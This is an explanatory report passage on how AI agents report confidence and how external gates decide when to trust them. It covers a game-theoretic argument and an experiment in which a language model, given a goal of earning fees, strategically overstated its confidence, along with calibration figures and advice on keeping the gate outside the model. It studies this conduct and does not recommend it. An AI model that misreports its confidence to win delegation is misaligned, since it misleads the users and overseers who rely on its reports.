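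On the last task, a strategic agent has no future fee to protect. If the user delegates after a high report, the agent earns more by always reporting high. In an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, so honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium.

Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium on the first task either. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent reported high confidence and then failed. A strategic agent would then have an incentive to exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't harm its reputation. An agent that cares about the second fee may exaggerate only some of the time. An agent can even benefit from reporting low confidence when its chance of success is high, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

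These results depend on a fee that doesn't depend on success and on a user who can't penalise a false report. They don't show how many real agents are strategic. Arghal and colleagues therefore used a language model as the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. Poor calibration can't explain the exaggeration, because the model had the correct probability for each task. But the experiment also gave it the goal of earning fees, so it doesn't show that models have this goal in ordinary use.

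The effect also appeared with real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The second row matters most for a gate, because recalibration can't restore the lost discrimination. In the version with known probabilities, the model's exaggeration would have removed 68% of the benefit of delegating for a trusting user, and 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model exaggerated.

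### Where the gate and the estimate should sit

The gate should be outside the model. In a further test, Wang and colleagues used a fixed rule to decide, from each model's stated confidence, whether to submit its answer. On HLE, the expert-level exam, this raised the scores of all ten models when the penalty was 10 or more. After adjustment for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17.

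Yet all ten averages were still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The rule was right, but the confidence it used was too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% and had a calibration error of 50 points.

The estimate of actual confidence should therefore come from evidence that the agent can't edit and isn't rewarded in training for changing. Test results and records of past outcomes are the safest, as long as the agent doesn't write the tests or grade its own work. Token probabilities, samples and probes are also useful, but developers need to recalibrate them whenever they retrain the model. If the gate's decisions feed into that training, even indirectly, the developers should test the new model with a signal that wasn't used in training. If the gap shrinks but accuracy doesn't improve, the agent may only be hedging more,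 which could be an improvement. If estimates of actual confidence rise without a gain in accuracy, that is a warning sign. Antahkarana's gate similarly rejects changes that raise only confidence.

The chess results suggest fitting the confidence estimate to the moment when the agent acts and keeping a separate record for high-confidence actions. A probe like Goel's could run earlier, and when it raised an alarm, the agent would go back and check a step before the error spread.

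The gate also needs evidence about the claims it blocks because, like the user in the confidence game, it gets no feedback on work it rejects. If nobody checks those claims, the gate could be blocking mostly sound ones, as the veto does in Agolli's example, and its record would still look good. Checking 50 blocked claims at random would estimate their accuracy to within about 14 percentage points. That is too rough to set a precise threshold, but it would show whether blocked claims predicted to be right 40% of the time are actually right 80% of the time.
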